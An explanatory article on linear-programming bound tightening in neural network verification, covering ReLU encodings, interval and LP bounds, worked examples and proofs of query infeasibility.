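# Linear-programming bound tightening before search in neural network verification

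## What does a verification query ask, and why does it need bounds on every neuron?

Neural network verification means trying to prove that a trained network satisfies a stated property on every input in a given set. Testing cannot prove this, because the set usually contains infinitely many inputs. A verifier is a program that takes a network and a property and looks for either a proof or a counterexample. Many verifiers begin by computing a lower and an upper bound on the value of each neuron. Bound tightening means narrowing the range between these bounds, and one way to do it is to solve many small optimisation problems called linear programs. Sometimes the tighter bounds are enough to prove the property without a search.

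In an early case, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (*Reluplex*, 2017) studied 45 networks from a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network takes as input the speed and course of the aircraft and of a nearby intruder, and outputs an advisory such as "clear of conflict" or a turn. They proved, for example, that the network never outputs "clear of conflict" when the intruder is close enough and on a collision course.

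### Networks, input sets and queries

A feed-forward network is a stack of layers. As Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, defines it, a layer multiplies the previous layer's values by a matrix of weights, adds a vector of constants (the biases) and applies an activation function to the result. In the networks considered here that function is the ReLU, max(x, 0), which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. With y₀ for the input, layer i computes

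xᵢ = Wᵢyᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ and then yᵢ = max(xᵢ, 0),

where the maximum applies to each neuron separately. The value x that enters a neuron's ReLU is its pre-activation value, and y is what leaves it. The last layer has no ReLU. In a classifier it holds one score per label, and the label with the highest score is the network's answer. Convolutional networks fit the same definition: many of their weights are zero and others are equal to one another.

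*Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (Shmuel and Katz, 2026) defines a verification query as a network, a set of allowed inputs, and a set of outputs that usually represents unsafe behaviour. The query is satisfiable (SAT) if some allowed input produces an output in the unsafe set, and unsatisfiable (UNSAT), or infeasible, if none does. Counterintuitively, "infeasible" is the good result, because it means the property holds. If the query is satisfiable, the network violates the property, and the input that satisfies the query is the counterexample.

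The standard input set is a small box around one image, in which each pixel may differ from its original value by at most ε, independently of the others. This box, the l∞ ball of radius ε, amounts to two linear inequalities per pixel, plus limits that keep pixel values in their legal range, say 0 to 1. The usual property, called local robustness, is that every image in the box gets the same label as the original. Bollig also lists fairness (changing a sensitive attribute such as gender must not change a loan decision) and the equivalence of two networks.

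Suppose the classifier has ten labels and the true label's score is sₜ. Robustness then says that sₜ is greater than each of the nine rival scores sᵣ over the whole box. One can turn this into nine queries, each with a single unsafe condition, sᵣ ≥ sₜ. The image is robust if all nine are infeasible, and one satisfiable query is enough to show that it is not. Or one can put a single query, as Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, do: is there an image in the box for which sₜ is smaller than the maximum of the rival scores? (The two versions disagree about exact ties, which rarely matters in practice but does decide whether an inequality is strict.)

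Using a single query avoids repetition but adds a nonlinear operation, the maximum. A few extra ReLUs can compute it, because max(s, t) = max(s − t, 0) + t. Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues (2019), in *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, use this kind of construction to bring any property made of linear inequalities joined by "and" and "or" into one form. They append layers until the network has one output, and the property holds exactly when that output is positive on the whole input set. Shmuel and Katz also reduce queries to a single output but with the opposite sign, so that a positive value is unsafe. Anyone comparing bounds from two papers therefore has to check which convention each uses. File formats have converged. The verifiers in the 2026 competition read networks in the ONNX format and properties in the VNNLIB format, according to Ladner, Kaulen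 and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*.

### Why an exact answer is expensive

All the difficulty comes from the ReLUs. Fixing every ReLU in advance as on (x ≥ 0 and y = x) or off (x ≤ 0 and y = 0) makes the network a linear function of its input and each rival-label query a linear program. A linear program is the problem of finding real values that satisfy a list of linear inequalities and minimize or maximize a linear expression. Algorithms can solve linear programs in polynomial time, but *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks* (Ehlers, 2017) notes that the simplex method is often faster in practice, despite its exponential worst case.

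But nobody knows the right on/off pattern beforehand, and n ReLUs have 2ⁿ patterns. Each ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLUs, so a verifier that tries every pattern must solve about 2 × 10⁹⁰ linear programs.

A cleverer method probably can't avoid the explosion in every case, because the problem is NP-complete. A computer can check a proposed solution quickly, but no known algorithm finds one in polynomial time on all instances. Katz and colleagues claimed NP-completeness in 2017, and Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, found and repaired gaps in the proof. The original proof used the violating input as the solution to check, without showing that such an input can always be written down briefly. Sälzer and Lange use the on/off pattern instead, since a linear program can determine whether a violating input exists once the pattern is known.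 They also proved that the problem stays hard for networks with one layer and a single output. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) proves NP-completeness for deep networks only four neurons wide.

The right pattern is a short proof that a query is satisfiable. No comparably short proof of infeasibility works in general, and in the worst case the verifier must rule out every pattern.

Sälzer and Lange's argument also implies that the problem is solvable in polynomial time if the number of ReLUs stays below a fixed limit, because the number of patterns is then bounded too. Many ReLUs in a large network do not count towards that limit. Suppose a verifier has bounds l and u such that l ≤ x ≤ u for every allowed input, where x is a neuron's pre-activation value. If l ≥ 0, the ReLU is always on, and if u ≤ 0, it is always off. In both cases it is *stable*, meaning that it is linear over the whole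 input set. If l < 0 < u, the ReLU is *unstable*, and only an unstable ReLU doubles the number of cases.

Tjeng and colleagues measured how much this matters on classifiers for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with ε = 0.1. Two of their networks had the same architecture, with 4,804 ReLUs each, but were trained differently. One had 121 unstable ReLUs on average and took 3.5 seconds per image, while the other had 546 and took 136 seconds. A network with 48,064 ReLUs, 312 of them unstable, took 46 seconds, while one with only 500 ReLUs, 298 of them unstable, took 312 seconds. The number of unstable ReLUs is therefore a better guide to solving time than the total number, but the last two networks show that other factors matter too. In the larger of those two, the bounds alone excluded about seven labels per image on average, and in the smaller they excluded none.

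### Complete and incomplete verifiers

A *complete* verifier decides every query, given enough time, while an *incomplete* one may return "unknown". Incomplete verifiers use an outer approximation, a set that contains every output the network can produce and some that it cannot. If this set does not intersect the unsafe set, the query is proven infeasible. If it does, the intersection may contain only outputs that no input produces, so the result is inconclusive.

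The gap can be wide. On small MNIST networks trained without verification in mind, Tjeng and colleagues compared the true distance to the nearest misclassified image with the distance that several incomplete verifiers of the time could guarantee. In the l∞ norm, the best guarantee was less than half the true distance. A complete verifier also returns "unknown" if it runs out of time, and in practice every verifier has a time limit, but the user can get more answers by letting it run longer.

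Verifiers usually achieve completeness through branch and bound. The verifier computes a lower bound on the network's output, using Bunel and colleagues' single-output form, in which a positive output is safe. If the lower bound is positive, the verifier stops. If not, it tries some concrete inputs, and any that gives a negative output is a counterexample. If it finds none, it splits the query in two, most often by taking an unstable ReLU and assuming x ≥ 0 in one half and x ≤ 0 in the other, or by cutting the input box along one side. Each half has an added constraint, so its bounds are tighter. The verifier discards every subproblem whose lower bound is positive and splits the others again. When none is left, the original query is infeasible. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) explains that interval arithmetic and CROWN, a method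 that bounds neurons by linear functions of earlier ones, are incomplete alone but become complete with branching. With enough splits, every ReLU is fixed and the remaining problem is a linear program, which can be solved exactly.

### Writing a ReLU with its bounds

One can also hand the entire query to a general-purpose solver for mixed-integer linear programs (MILPs), which are linear programs in which some variables may take only whole-number values. Tjeng and colleagues replace y = max(x, 0) by four inequalities and one on/off variable a:

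- y ≥ x
- y ≥ 0
- y ≤ u·a
- y ≤ x − l(1 − a)
- a ∈ {0, 1}

The two values of a reproduce the two halves of the ReLU exactly. When a = 0, the third line forces y down to 0, and the first then requires x ≤ 0. The fourth line becomes y ≤ x − l, which excludes nothing because x is never below l. When a = 1, the first and fourth lines force y to equal x, and the second then requires x ≥ 0. The third line becomes y ≤ u, which also excludes nothing.

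This encoding requires valid constants l and u for every unstable ReLU in every layer. If a verifier used l = −1 for a neuron that can reach −3, then at x = −3 with a = 0 the fourth line would require y ≤ −2 and the second y ≥ 0. The encoding would then exclude a real input, possibly the only counterexample. *Fast and Complete* (2020) notes that building a linear program for a branch-and-bound subproblem also requires a lower and an upper bound for each activation.

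A stable ReLU does not need this encoding. The verifier writes y = 0 if u ≤ 0 and y = x if l ≥ 0, without the variable a.

Any valid bounds give a correct encoding of an unstable ReLU, but tighter bounds give a more useful one. A MILP solver does its own branch and bound, and it starts by letting a take any value between 0 and 1. This turns the problem into a linear program and the ReLU into its triangle relaxation. At x = 0 the true output is 0, but the relaxation allows larger values. With l = −1 and u = 1, the last two inequalities become y ≤ a and y ≤ 1 − a, so y can reach 0.5, at a = 0.5. With l = −10 and u = 10, they become y ≤ 10a and y ≤ 10(1 − a), so y can reach 5. The looser bounds therefore allow ten times as much error, which carries into the next layer.

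In one test on a full verifier, Tjeng and colleagues computed the bounds as if the input could be any legal image and imposed the ε-box only afterwards. The mean time in the MILP solver rose from 0.08 to 56 seconds per image, and the mean number of subproblems it explored rose from about 2 to about 650.

### The cheapest bounds

Where do l and u come from? The simplest source is interval bound propagation (IBP), which is interval arithmetic applied one layer at a time. Suppose a neuron computes x = w·y + b, and each of its inputs yⱼ lies between lⱼ and uⱼ. To get the largest conceivable x, positive weights take the upper bound of their input and negative weights the lower:

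u = b + Σ(wⱼ > 0) wⱼuⱼ + Σ(wⱼ < 0) wⱼlⱼ

To get the smallest, swap the two:

l = b + Σ(wⱼ > 0) wⱼlⱼ + Σ(wⱼ < 0) wⱼuⱼ

Suppose a neuron computes x = 2p − 3q + 1, with p between 0 and 1 and q between 0.2 and 0.5. Its upper bound is 2·1 − 3·0.2 + 1 = 2.4 and its lower bound is 2·0 − 3·0.5 + 1 = −0.5, so the ReLU is unstable and the next layer receives a value between 0 and 2.4. If a better method shows that p is at least 0.3, the lower bound rises to 2·0.3 − 3·0.5 + 1 = 0.1. The ReLU is then stably on and no longer needs a binary variable. Bounds matter even on neurons far from the output, because both improvements and slack in one layer's bounds pass to later layers.

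IBP takes about as much computation as running the network a couple of times. Its bounds are exact in the first layer, because the pixels of an l∞ ball vary independently, but usually not in later layers, where a neuron's inputs depend on the same pixels and the formulas don't account for this.

A toy network from Bunel and colleagues shows how this can prevent a proof. It has two inputs, v₁ and v₂, each between −2 and 2. One hidden neuron receives v₁ + v₂ and the other −v₁ − v₂, and the output is minus the sum of the two ReLUs. The property to prove is that the output always exceeds −5. By the interval formulas, each hidden neuron's pre-activation value lies between −4 and 4, so each ReLU outputs between 0 and 4, and the network's output lies between −8 and 0. Since −8 is below −5, these bounds don't settle the query. But reaching −8 would require both ReLUs to equal 4 at once, and the two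 pre-activation values are negatives of each other, so at most one ReLU can be positive. The output therefore never falls below −4, which means the property is true and the query is infeasible.

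## How does linear programming tighten a neuron's bounds?

Interval propagation fails to find the proof in that example because it drops the equations that tie both hidden neurons to the same two inputs. LP tightening keeps those equations in a linear program whose variables are the inputs and all earlier neurons, then minimizes and maximizes a neuron's pre-activation value. But a linear program cannot contain the condition y = max(x, 0), so every unstable ReLU must first be replaced with linear constraints.

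### From the on/off variable to a triangle

The mixed-integer encoding already contains the substitute. Keep its four inequalities, but let a take any value from 0 to 1. Two of them, y ≥ x and y ≥ 0, don't involve a. The other two limit y from above:

y ≤ u·a and y ≤ x − l(1 − a)

Fix some x between l and u. How large can y be? The first limit rises as a grows, because u is positive, and the second falls, because l is negative. The most generous a is therefore the one at which the two limits are equal. Solving u·a = x − l(1 − a) gives a = (x − l)/(u − l), which does lie between 0 and 1. Putting it back into y ≤ u·a gives an upper limit without a, and the relaxed ReLU comes down to three inequalities:

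- y ≥ 0
- y ≥ x
- y ≤ u(x − l)/(u − l)

The linear constraints describe a triangle with corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). Its two lower sides are the graph of the ReLU, flat up to zero and then rising, and its third side joins the ends of the graph. The triangle is the smallest convex relaxation of a single ReLU because all three corners lie on the graph, so any convex region that contains the graph also contains the triangle. The triangle's area is −l·u/2, so halving both bounds cuts it to a quarter.

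Ehlers introduced the triangle to neural network verification in 2017, writing the three inequalities without an on/off variable. Tjeng and colleagues note that their encoding reduces to that form when its on/off variable a may be fractional. In *ReLU networks as surrogate models in mixed-integer linear programs*, Grimstad and Andersson (2019) derive the same upper line and point out that a relaxed ReLU can have a positive output even when its pre-activation value is negative. They also note that the line depends on both bounds, so raising l lowers it, as does lowering u.

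The second property is a reason to compute l and u separately. *Maximum Resilience of Artificial Neural Networks* (Cheng, Nührenberg and Ruess, 2017) used a single constant M for each ReLU, large enough that x ≥ −M and y ≤ M. For a neuron whose pre-activation value lies between −3 and 1, M must be at least 3. With M = 3, the relaxed output at x = 0 can reach 1.5. With l = −3 and u = 1, it can reach only 0.75.

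### Two linear programs per neuron

Take a neuron in layer k with weights w and bias b. LP tightening first minimises and then maximises

w·yₖ₋₁ + b

over all values of the inputs and the earlier neurons that satisfy these constraints:

- y₀ lies in the input set.
- xᵢ = Wᵢyᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ for every earlier layer i.
- y = x for every earlier ReLU that is stably on, and y = 0 for every one that is stably off.
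- The three triangle inequalities hold for every earlier ReLU that is unstable.

The minimum is the neuron's new lower bound, and the maximum is its new upper bound. The constraints leave out the neuron's own ReLU, the other neurons in its layer, and everything after that layer. The input set must be defined by linear inequalities, as the l∞ ball is.

A network with 300 ReLUs needs at most 600 of these programs, plus two for each output, instead of one for each of its 2³⁰⁰ on/off patterns. The resulting bounds can be looser than a neuron's true range, because each program also allows combinations of neuron values that no input produces.

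Grimstad and Andersson show that interval bounds are also the solutions of a pair of linear programs, but much smaller ones whose only constraints are the ranges of the previous layer's outputs. The larger programs imply those ranges and add further constraints, so LP bounds are never looser than interval bounds that start from the same previous-layer bounds.

Tjeng and colleagues describe choosing a method as deciding how much of the earlier network to keep and how many of its on/off variables to relax. Interval propagation keeps one layer. LP and MILP tightening both keep every earlier layer, but LP tightening relaxes all the on/off variables and MILP tightening relaxes none.

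### A network small enough to work by hand

An example network has two inputs, each between −1 and 1, and two layers of two neurons each. For this example only, x₁ and x₂ are the inputs, a₁ and a₂ are the first layer's pre-activation values, h₁ and h₂ are its ReLU outputs, and b₁ and b₂ are the second layer's pre-activation values.

a₁ = x₁ + x₂ and a₂ = x₁ − x₂

h₁ = max(a₁, 0) and h₂ = max(a₂, 0)

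b₁ = h₁ + h₂ − 3 and b₂ = h₁ − h₂

Interval arithmetic bounds a₁ and a₂ between −2 and 2, so h₁ and h₂ lie between 0 and 2. This gives b₁ a range of −3 to 1, so its ReLU counts as unstable.

For the linear program, draw the triangles of the first layer. With l = −2 and u = 2 the upper line is h ≤ 2(a + 2)/4, or h ≤ a/2 + 1. Adding the two upper lines gives

h₁ + h₂ ≤ (a₁ + a₂)/2 + 2 = x₁ + 2

because x₂ cancels out of a₁ + a₂. It follows that b₁ ≤ x₁ − 1, and since x₁ is at most 1, b₁ ≤ 0. The ReLU is stably off.

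Reaching the interval bound of 1 would require h₁ and h₂ to both equal 2. Then x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ would both be 2, so x₁ would be 2, which is outside the input set. The linear program excludes this combination because it contains the equations for a₁ and a₂.

It does not exclude every impossible combination. At x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, both pre-activation values are 1 and both ReLUs really output 1, but the triangles let each output reach 1.5. That is enough to bring b₁ up to 0, so 0 is the true optimum of the linear program. The true maximum of b₁ is −1. (If both ReLUs are on, their sum is 2x₁, which is at most 2. If only one is on, it is at most 2 by itself.)

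| Value | Interval bounds | LP bounds | Exact range |
|---|---|---|---|
| a₁, a₂ | [−2, 2] | [−2, 2] | [−2, 2] |
| b₁ | [−3, 1] | [−3, 0] | [−3, −1] |
| b₂ | [−2, 2] | [−2, 2] | [−2, 2] |

The linear program does not tighten the bounds on b₂, because actual inputs reach both interval extremes. The input (1, 1) gives h₁ = 2 and h₂ = 0, and (1, −1) gives h₁ = 0 and h₂ = 2.

The remaining error in b₁ comes from relaxing each ReLU with a triangle, which is the best relaxation only when nothing is known about x except its bounds. Here x is a weighted sum of variables that have their own bounds, and Tjeng and colleagues point out that one can then add further constraints. In this network, h₁ ≤ 1 + x₂ holds for every input because x₁ never exceeds 1. For the same reason, h₂ ≤ 1 − x₂. Neither constraint follows from the triangles, and summing them gives h₁ + h₂ ≤ 2, so b₁ ≤ −1, which is the exact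 answer. Such constraints have not replaced the simpler encoding. According to Plate, Hahn and colleagues (2025), in *An analysis of optimization problems involving ReLU neural networks*, Anderson and colleagues published a formulation in 2020 that gives the tightest possible relaxation of each neuron but needs extra variables, and their own experiments showed no significant gain in performance.

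### The pass through the layers

The triangles in a neuron's linear program need bounds on all earlier neurons. LP tightening therefore works through the network from front to back:

1. Compute interval bounds for every neuron.
2. Keep the interval bounds of the first layer.
3. For each neuron in the next layer, solve the two linear programs and replace its bounds with the results.
4. Redraw the triangles of that layer with the new bounds. Where a ReLU has become stable, write y = x or y = 0 instead.
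5. Add that layer to the linear program and go back to step 3, until the output layer has its bounds too.

When the input set is a box, the inputs vary independently, so the first layer's interval bounds are already exact and linear programs cannot improve them. Tjeng and colleagues therefore use only interval arithmetic for that layer. On other input sets, a linear program can tighten even the first layer's bounds. If the inputs in the worked example also had to satisfy x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1, the linear program would give a₁ ≤ 1, while the interval formula would still give a₁ ≤ 2.

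The order in which the verifier tightens neurons affects the bounds it finds. Suppose the worked network has a third layer, and one of its neurons receives only max(b₁, 0). If the verifier tightens b₁ first, b₁ gets its new upper bound of 0, its ReLU is off, and the third-layer neuron has an upper bound of 0. If the verifier starts with the third layer, the triangle for b₁ still comes from the interval bounds −3 and 1, so its upper line is (b₁ + 3)/4. The linear program implies b₁ ≤ 0, but at b₁ = 0 that line still allows an output of 0.75. This bound is valid but needlessly loose, and the verifier would have to solve the same program again after tightening b₁ to improve it.

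If the layers are processed from input to output, one pass is enough. The linear programs for layer k depend only on earlier layers, whose bounds are already final, so a second pass would solve the same programs again. Interval bounds for deeper layers are therefore of limited use, though they can show that a ReLU is already stable and needs no linear program, or serve as a fallback if the solver fails.

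Two neurons in the same layer do not appear in each other's programs, so a verifier can solve those programs at the same time. Fischetti and Jo (2017), in *Deep Neural Networks as 0-1 Mixed Integer Linear Programs*, suggest spreading each layer's programs over a cluster of computers, which need not communicate while solving them. Badilla, Goycoolea and colleagues (2023), in *Computational Tradeoffs of Optimization-Based Bound Tightening in ReLU Networks*, parallelised the loop over a layer's neurons. The layers must still be processed one after another.

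Ehlers instead had each linear program cover the whole network, including later layers, and the unsafe condition from the query. This can give tighter bounds, because the neuron then ranges only over values compatible with a violation. These bounds hold for every possible counterexample but perhaps not for every allowed input, so they are not pre-activation bounds in the ordinary sense. A verifier can use them to search for a counterexample to that query but cannot reuse them for a different query on the same inputs.

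Information now also travels backwards, from the output towards the input, so repeating the pass can tighten the bounds further. Ehlers's tool, Planet, starts from interval bounds and repeats the tightening until the total change in all bounds falls below 1.0. On large networks, it stops after 5,000 updates, provided every neuron has been updated at least three times.

Grimstad and Andersson tested how much the backward information helps by narrowing the permitted output of ten randomly initialised networks, each with 50 hidden ReLUs, from the range [−1, 1] to the single value 0. As the range shrank, only the procedure that kept every on/off variable in the whole network as an integer produced markedly tighter bounds. The linear programs gained little. The networks were tiny and untrained, so the result may not carry over to real verification queries, but it supports Grimstad and Andersson's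 advice to work from front to back even when the output has constraints.

The order of neurons within a layer seems to matter even less. Plate and colleagues use a fixed order, citing a 2021 comparison by Rössig and Petkovic in which more elaborate orderings had no advantage.

### Why the bounds are valid

The proof that LP tightening never produces an invalid bound is short, and it goes layer by layer.

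Take any allowed input, run the real network on it, and write down the value of every neuron. The first layer's interval bounds are valid, so they contain the recorded values there. Now suppose that the bounds of all layers before layer k contain the recorded values. Then those values satisfy every constraint in the linear programs for layer k:

- The input is in the input set.
- The equations between layers hold, because the network computed the values with them.
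- Each earlier ReLU has a recorded x between l and u. If it is unstable, the pair (x, max(x, 0)) lies on one of the two lower sides of its triangle. If it is stable, the equation y = x or y = 0 is correct.

The recorded values are therefore a feasible point of the linear program, so the neuron's recorded pre-activation value lies between the program's minimum and maximum, which are the new bounds. The same argument applies to layer k + 1 and to each later layer up to the output. Since the input was arbitrary, the bounds hold for every such input.

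Grimstad and Andersson explain this in terms of set inclusion. The relaxed network's feasible set contains the real network's, and the extra points can only lower a minimum or raise a maximum. For the same reason, a verifier may leave out constraints, such as those for later layers, to save time. Adding a constraint is safe only if every allowed input satisfies it. This is generally not true of the unsafe condition, so Ehlers's bounds need the narrower reading.

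The argument relies on the solver returning the true optimum or a value on the safe side of it. If the solver stops early while maximising, the value of the best point found so far may be below the maximum, so it cannot be relied on as an upper bound. The dual bound is safe because the solver has proved that the maximum cannot exceed it. Badilla and colleagues use the dual bound when the solver cannot finish one of their mixed-integer problems.

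For a linear program, a dual bound amounts to a weighted sum of the constraints. The hand calculation for b₁ was one: it added the upper lines for h₁ and h₂ to the constraint x₁ ≤ 1, and b₁ ≤ 0 followed without any search over inputs. (All of this assumes exact arithmetic, which most solvers do not use.)

### Where the method came from

The idea is older than neural network verification. Solvers for nonconvex optimisation problems replace the difficult constraints with a convex relaxation, minimise and maximise each variable over it, and use the narrower ranges to build a tighter relaxation. This is called optimisation-based bound tightening (OBBT). Grimstad and Andersson apply the name to ReLU networks and contrast it with feasibility-based bound tightening, which uses interval arithmetic. LP tightening is OBBT with the triangle relaxation.

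Several groups brought versions of bound tightening to neural networks in 2017. Ehlers solved linear programs. Cheng and colleagues, working from mixed-integer programming, used interval arithmetic to get small values of M and dropped the on/off variable wherever the intervals already determined which side of the ReLU applied. Tjeng and colleagues credit both Cheng's group and Fischetti and Jo with the exact form of the per-neuron problem, in which the on/off variables stay integers.

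Fischetti and Jo use nearly the same front-to-back pass, which they describe as in the spirit of earlier work on mixed-integer programs. For each neuron, they delete the rest of its layer and everything after it, solve the remaining model twice, and use the results as bounds in the models for later layers. Their models are mixed-integer programs, so this is MILP tightening, with a time limit on each solve.

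They also computed the bounds once per network, over all legal pixel values, and saved them in a file. Any later query on that network can soundly reuse them, because bounds that hold on a set of inputs also hold on every subset of it. However, they are looser than bounds computed for a small box around one image.

Tjeng and colleagues (ICLR 2019) instead computed bounds for each image's ε-box. They used the linear program as a compromise between the speed of interval arithmetic and the tightness of solving the exact problem, and solved it only for ReLUs that interval arithmetic had left unstable. The basic procedure has changed little since. The version that Plate and colleagues used in 2025 still solves two relaxed problems per neuron, working from the input layer to the output.

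## How can tightened bounds prove a query infeasible without search?

When LP tightening reaches the output layer, the verifier has a lower and an upper bound on each output. If those bounds show that no allowed input produces an unsafe output, the verifier can stop. Otherwise, it can use linear programming in several other ways to try to finish the proof before splitting the problem into cases.

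### Comparing the output bound with the unsafe condition

The simplest way is to check whether the output's upper bound falls short of the unsafe value. For an example, add an output to the two-layer network of the previous section,

y = 2·max(b₁, 0) + max(b₂, 0),

and ask whether any allowed input gives y ≥ 2.5.

Interval arithmetic bounds b₁ between −3 and 1 and b₂ between −2 and 2. The two ReLUs then output at most 1 and 2, so the upper bound on y is 2·1 + 2 = 4, which does not prove the query infeasible.

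A verifier in a hurry might now solve just one linear program, which maximises y with the interval bounds still in the triangles. Write g₁ and g₂ for the outputs of the two second-layer ReLUs. Their upper lines are

g₁ ≤ (b₁ + 3)/4 = (h₁ + h₂)/4

g₂ ≤ (b₂ + 2)/2 = (h₁ − h₂)/2 + 1

Adding twice the first constraint to the second gives y ≤ h₁ + 1. Since h₁ is at most 2, y is at most 3. This bound is tighter than 4 but still too high to prove the query infeasible.

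The full front-to-back pass tightens b₁ first and finds b₁ ≤ 0. The first ReLU is therefore off and g₁ = 0, which leaves y = g₂ ≤ 2. Since 2 is less than 2.5, the query is infeasible. This proof depends on a tighter bound for a hidden neuron that the unsafe condition doesn't mention.

For local robustness, the output to bound is a rival label's score minus the true label's score. Plate and colleagues state that no allowed input gets the rival label if the exact maximum of this difference is negative. A linear program (LP) returns an upper bound on that maximum, so a negative LP bound also rules out the rival label.

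### Why the proof works in only one direction

A solution of the linear program need not be a counterexample, because the relaxation also allows outputs that no input produces. For instance, the hurried linear program reaches its maximum of 3 at the input (1, 1), where b₁ = −1. The real ReLU outputs 0 there, but the triangle allows 0.5. The real network outputs only 2 at (1, 1), so this input is not a counterexample.

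Testing the input was still worthwhile because running one input through the network takes almost no compute. If the question had been whether y ≥ 1.9 is possible, the same input would have been a real counterexample, even though the linear program's value for y was wrong.

*Global Optimization of Objective Functions Represented by ReLU Networks* (Strong, Wu et al., 2020) describes a stricter test in Reluplex, the algorithm on which the verifier Marabou was built. Reluplex checks whether the linear program's solution satisfies every actual ReLU constraint. If it does, the solution is a counterexample. Otherwise, the query remains open, and Reluplex either tries to repair the solution or splits on a ReLU.

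A relaxation can prove a query infeasible, but if it still contains any triangles, only a check against the real network can prove the query satisfiable.

### Adding the unsafe condition to the linear program

The verifier can add the unsafe condition to the linear program as a constraint and check whether a solution exists, instead of maximising the output and comparing it with that condition. If no solution exists, the query is infeasible.

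When the unsafe condition is a single inequality such as y ≥ 2.5, this gives the same verdict as maximising y over the same triangles. It can prove more when the condition joins several inequalities with "and". Suppose the example network is unsafe if h₁ ≥ 1.6 and h₂ ≥ 1.6 at the same input. Each can reach 2 on its own, so neither upper bound excludes the condition. But the first-layer triangles imply h₁ + h₂ ≤ x₁ + 2 ≤ 3, and the condition requires a sum of at least 3.2, so the linear program has no solution.

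Such conditions arise in real systems like ACAS Xu, which predicts a cost for each of its five advisories and, as Strong and colleagues explain, chooses the one with the lowest. For it to choose "clear of conflict", that advisory's cost must be no higher than each of the other four, so four inequalities must hold at once.

The solver can prove infeasibility with a Farkas certificate, a weighted sum of the constraints that yields a contradiction (here, 3.2 ≤ 3).

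### Using the unsafe condition to tighten the bounds

If the linear program does have a solution, the verifier can still use the unsafe condition to tighten bounds. It keeps the condition as a constraint while minimising and maximising each neuron's value, as Ehlers's Planet does. The resulting bounds hold only for counterexamples, which is enough for a proof by contradiction.

Ask of the example network whether h₁ + h₂ ≥ 2.5 is possible. The true maximum of the sum is 2, but the linear program allows 3, so neither the output bound nor the added condition settles the query at once. Suppose, then, that a counterexample exists:

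1. The triangles give h₁ + h₂ ≤ x₁ + 2. For the sum to reach 2.5, x₁ must be at least 0.5.
2. With x₁ between 0.5 and 1, a₁ and a₂ lie between −0.5 and 2. Before, their lower bound was −2.
3. The upper line of each redrawn triangle is h ≤ 2(a + 0.5)/2.5, or h ≤ 0.8a + 0.4.
4. Adding the two lines gives h₁ + h₂ ≤ 0.8(a₁ + a₂) + 0.8 = 1.6x₁ + 0.8, which is at most 2.4.

This contradicts the assumption that the sum is at least 2.5. The second pass therefore proves the query infeasible, even though the triangles still allow values well above the true maximum.

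In *Improving Neural Network Verification through Spurious Region Guided Refinement*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2020) work through a similar example, in which one output should always exceed another. DeepPoly, a method similar to CROWN that needs no LP solver, first gives a lower bound of −0.5 on the difference, which is too low to prove the property. Linear programs that include the property's negation as a constraint then narrow the ranges of the two inputs and the one unstable ReLU, and a second run of DeepPoly raises the bound to 0.25.

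Their tool, DeepSRGR, repeats these two steps for up to five rounds. More rounds seldom help. On one network, five rounds left 15 of 50 images unproven. Twenty rounds proved two more, and 50 rounds proved no others. For the images still unproven after 50 rounds, no ReLU changed its status after the ninth round.

Even when bounds tighten between rounds, DeepPoly's relaxation can allow points it previously excluded. The triangle relaxation always shrinks when its bounds tighten, but DeepPoly keeps only one of the triangle's two lower sides, whichever leaves the smaller area. For a neuron between −2 and 3, it keeps y ≥ x. If the upper bound drops to 1, it switches to y ≥ 0, which allows the false point x = 1, y = 0 that y ≥ x excluded. DeepSRGR avoids part of this loss of precision by using the full triangle in its linear programs.

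### When a lower bound passes an upper bound

The contradiction can also appear in the bounds of a single neuron or input. In the second pass above, the unsafe condition requires 1.6x₁ + 0.8 ≥ 2.5, so x₁ must be at least 1.0625, but the input set requires x₁ ≤ 1. No value of x₁ satisfies both, so no counterexample exists. One such contradiction anywhere in the network proves the query infeasible, because a counterexample would have to give every neuron a value within its bounds.

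A variable's lower bound can exceed its upper bound only when the two come from different calculations, for instance one that starts from the input set and another that starts from the unsafe condition. A single linear program never returns a minimum above its maximum. If its constraints contradict each other, the solver returns "infeasible" instead.

Wu, Barrett and colleagues (2022), in *Scalable Verification of GNN-Based Job Schedulers*, built a method called forward-backward analysis on this idea. They wanted to verify Decima, a neural network that decides which job a computing cluster should work on next. One property was that users cannot get their jobs scheduled sooner by overstating how much work the jobs involve. Written out as an ordinary feed-forward network with some connections that skip layers, Decima has 140 layers, counting linear and activation layers separately. Errors in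 the bounds can build up badly over that depth. The method works as follows:

1. A forward pass with DeepPoly bounds every neuron, starting from the input set.
2. A backward pass starts at the output and solves two linear programs per neuron. Each program contains the unsafe condition, the layers from that neuron to the output, and the forward bounds on those later layers. It leaves out the earlier layers.
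3. The verifier intersects each neuron's backward range with its forward range. If nothing remains, the property holds.
4. Otherwise, it runs the forward pass again with the narrower ranges and repeats the cycle.

In a small example network, the input set allows one hidden neuron to take values between −0.1 and 1, while a violation would require a value between −7.5 and −1.5. The ranges don't overlap, so the property holds.

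Wu and colleagues stop when a round no longer fixes any neuron as on or off, which usually happens within six rounds, and give whatever remains to a MILP solver. (Decima uses leaky ReLUs, which multiply negative numbers by a small constant instead of replacing them with zero. They also have two linear pieces, so the method is the same.)

Without the MILP solver, the analysis proved none of 298 scheduling queries using the forward pass alone, 105 after one backward round, and 119 after repeated rounds. The forward pass proved none partly because the test let users overstate their jobs by a factor of up to 8. The researchers chose this limit because the forward pass alone could already prove most properties when the factor was below 1.5. On robustness queries for two small MNIST classifiers, the forward pass proved 31 and 24 out of 100, and repeated rounds proved 56 and 46.

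These results, on trained networks with real properties, are more encouraging than Grimstad and Andersson's on tiny untrained ones. Each backward program leaves out the earlier layers, so without the unsafe condition it would have little to tighten the bounds with. Most of the gain therefore probably comes from that condition.

### Ruling out rival labels

A linear program cannot express "or", so a verifier usually checks robustness one rival label at a time.

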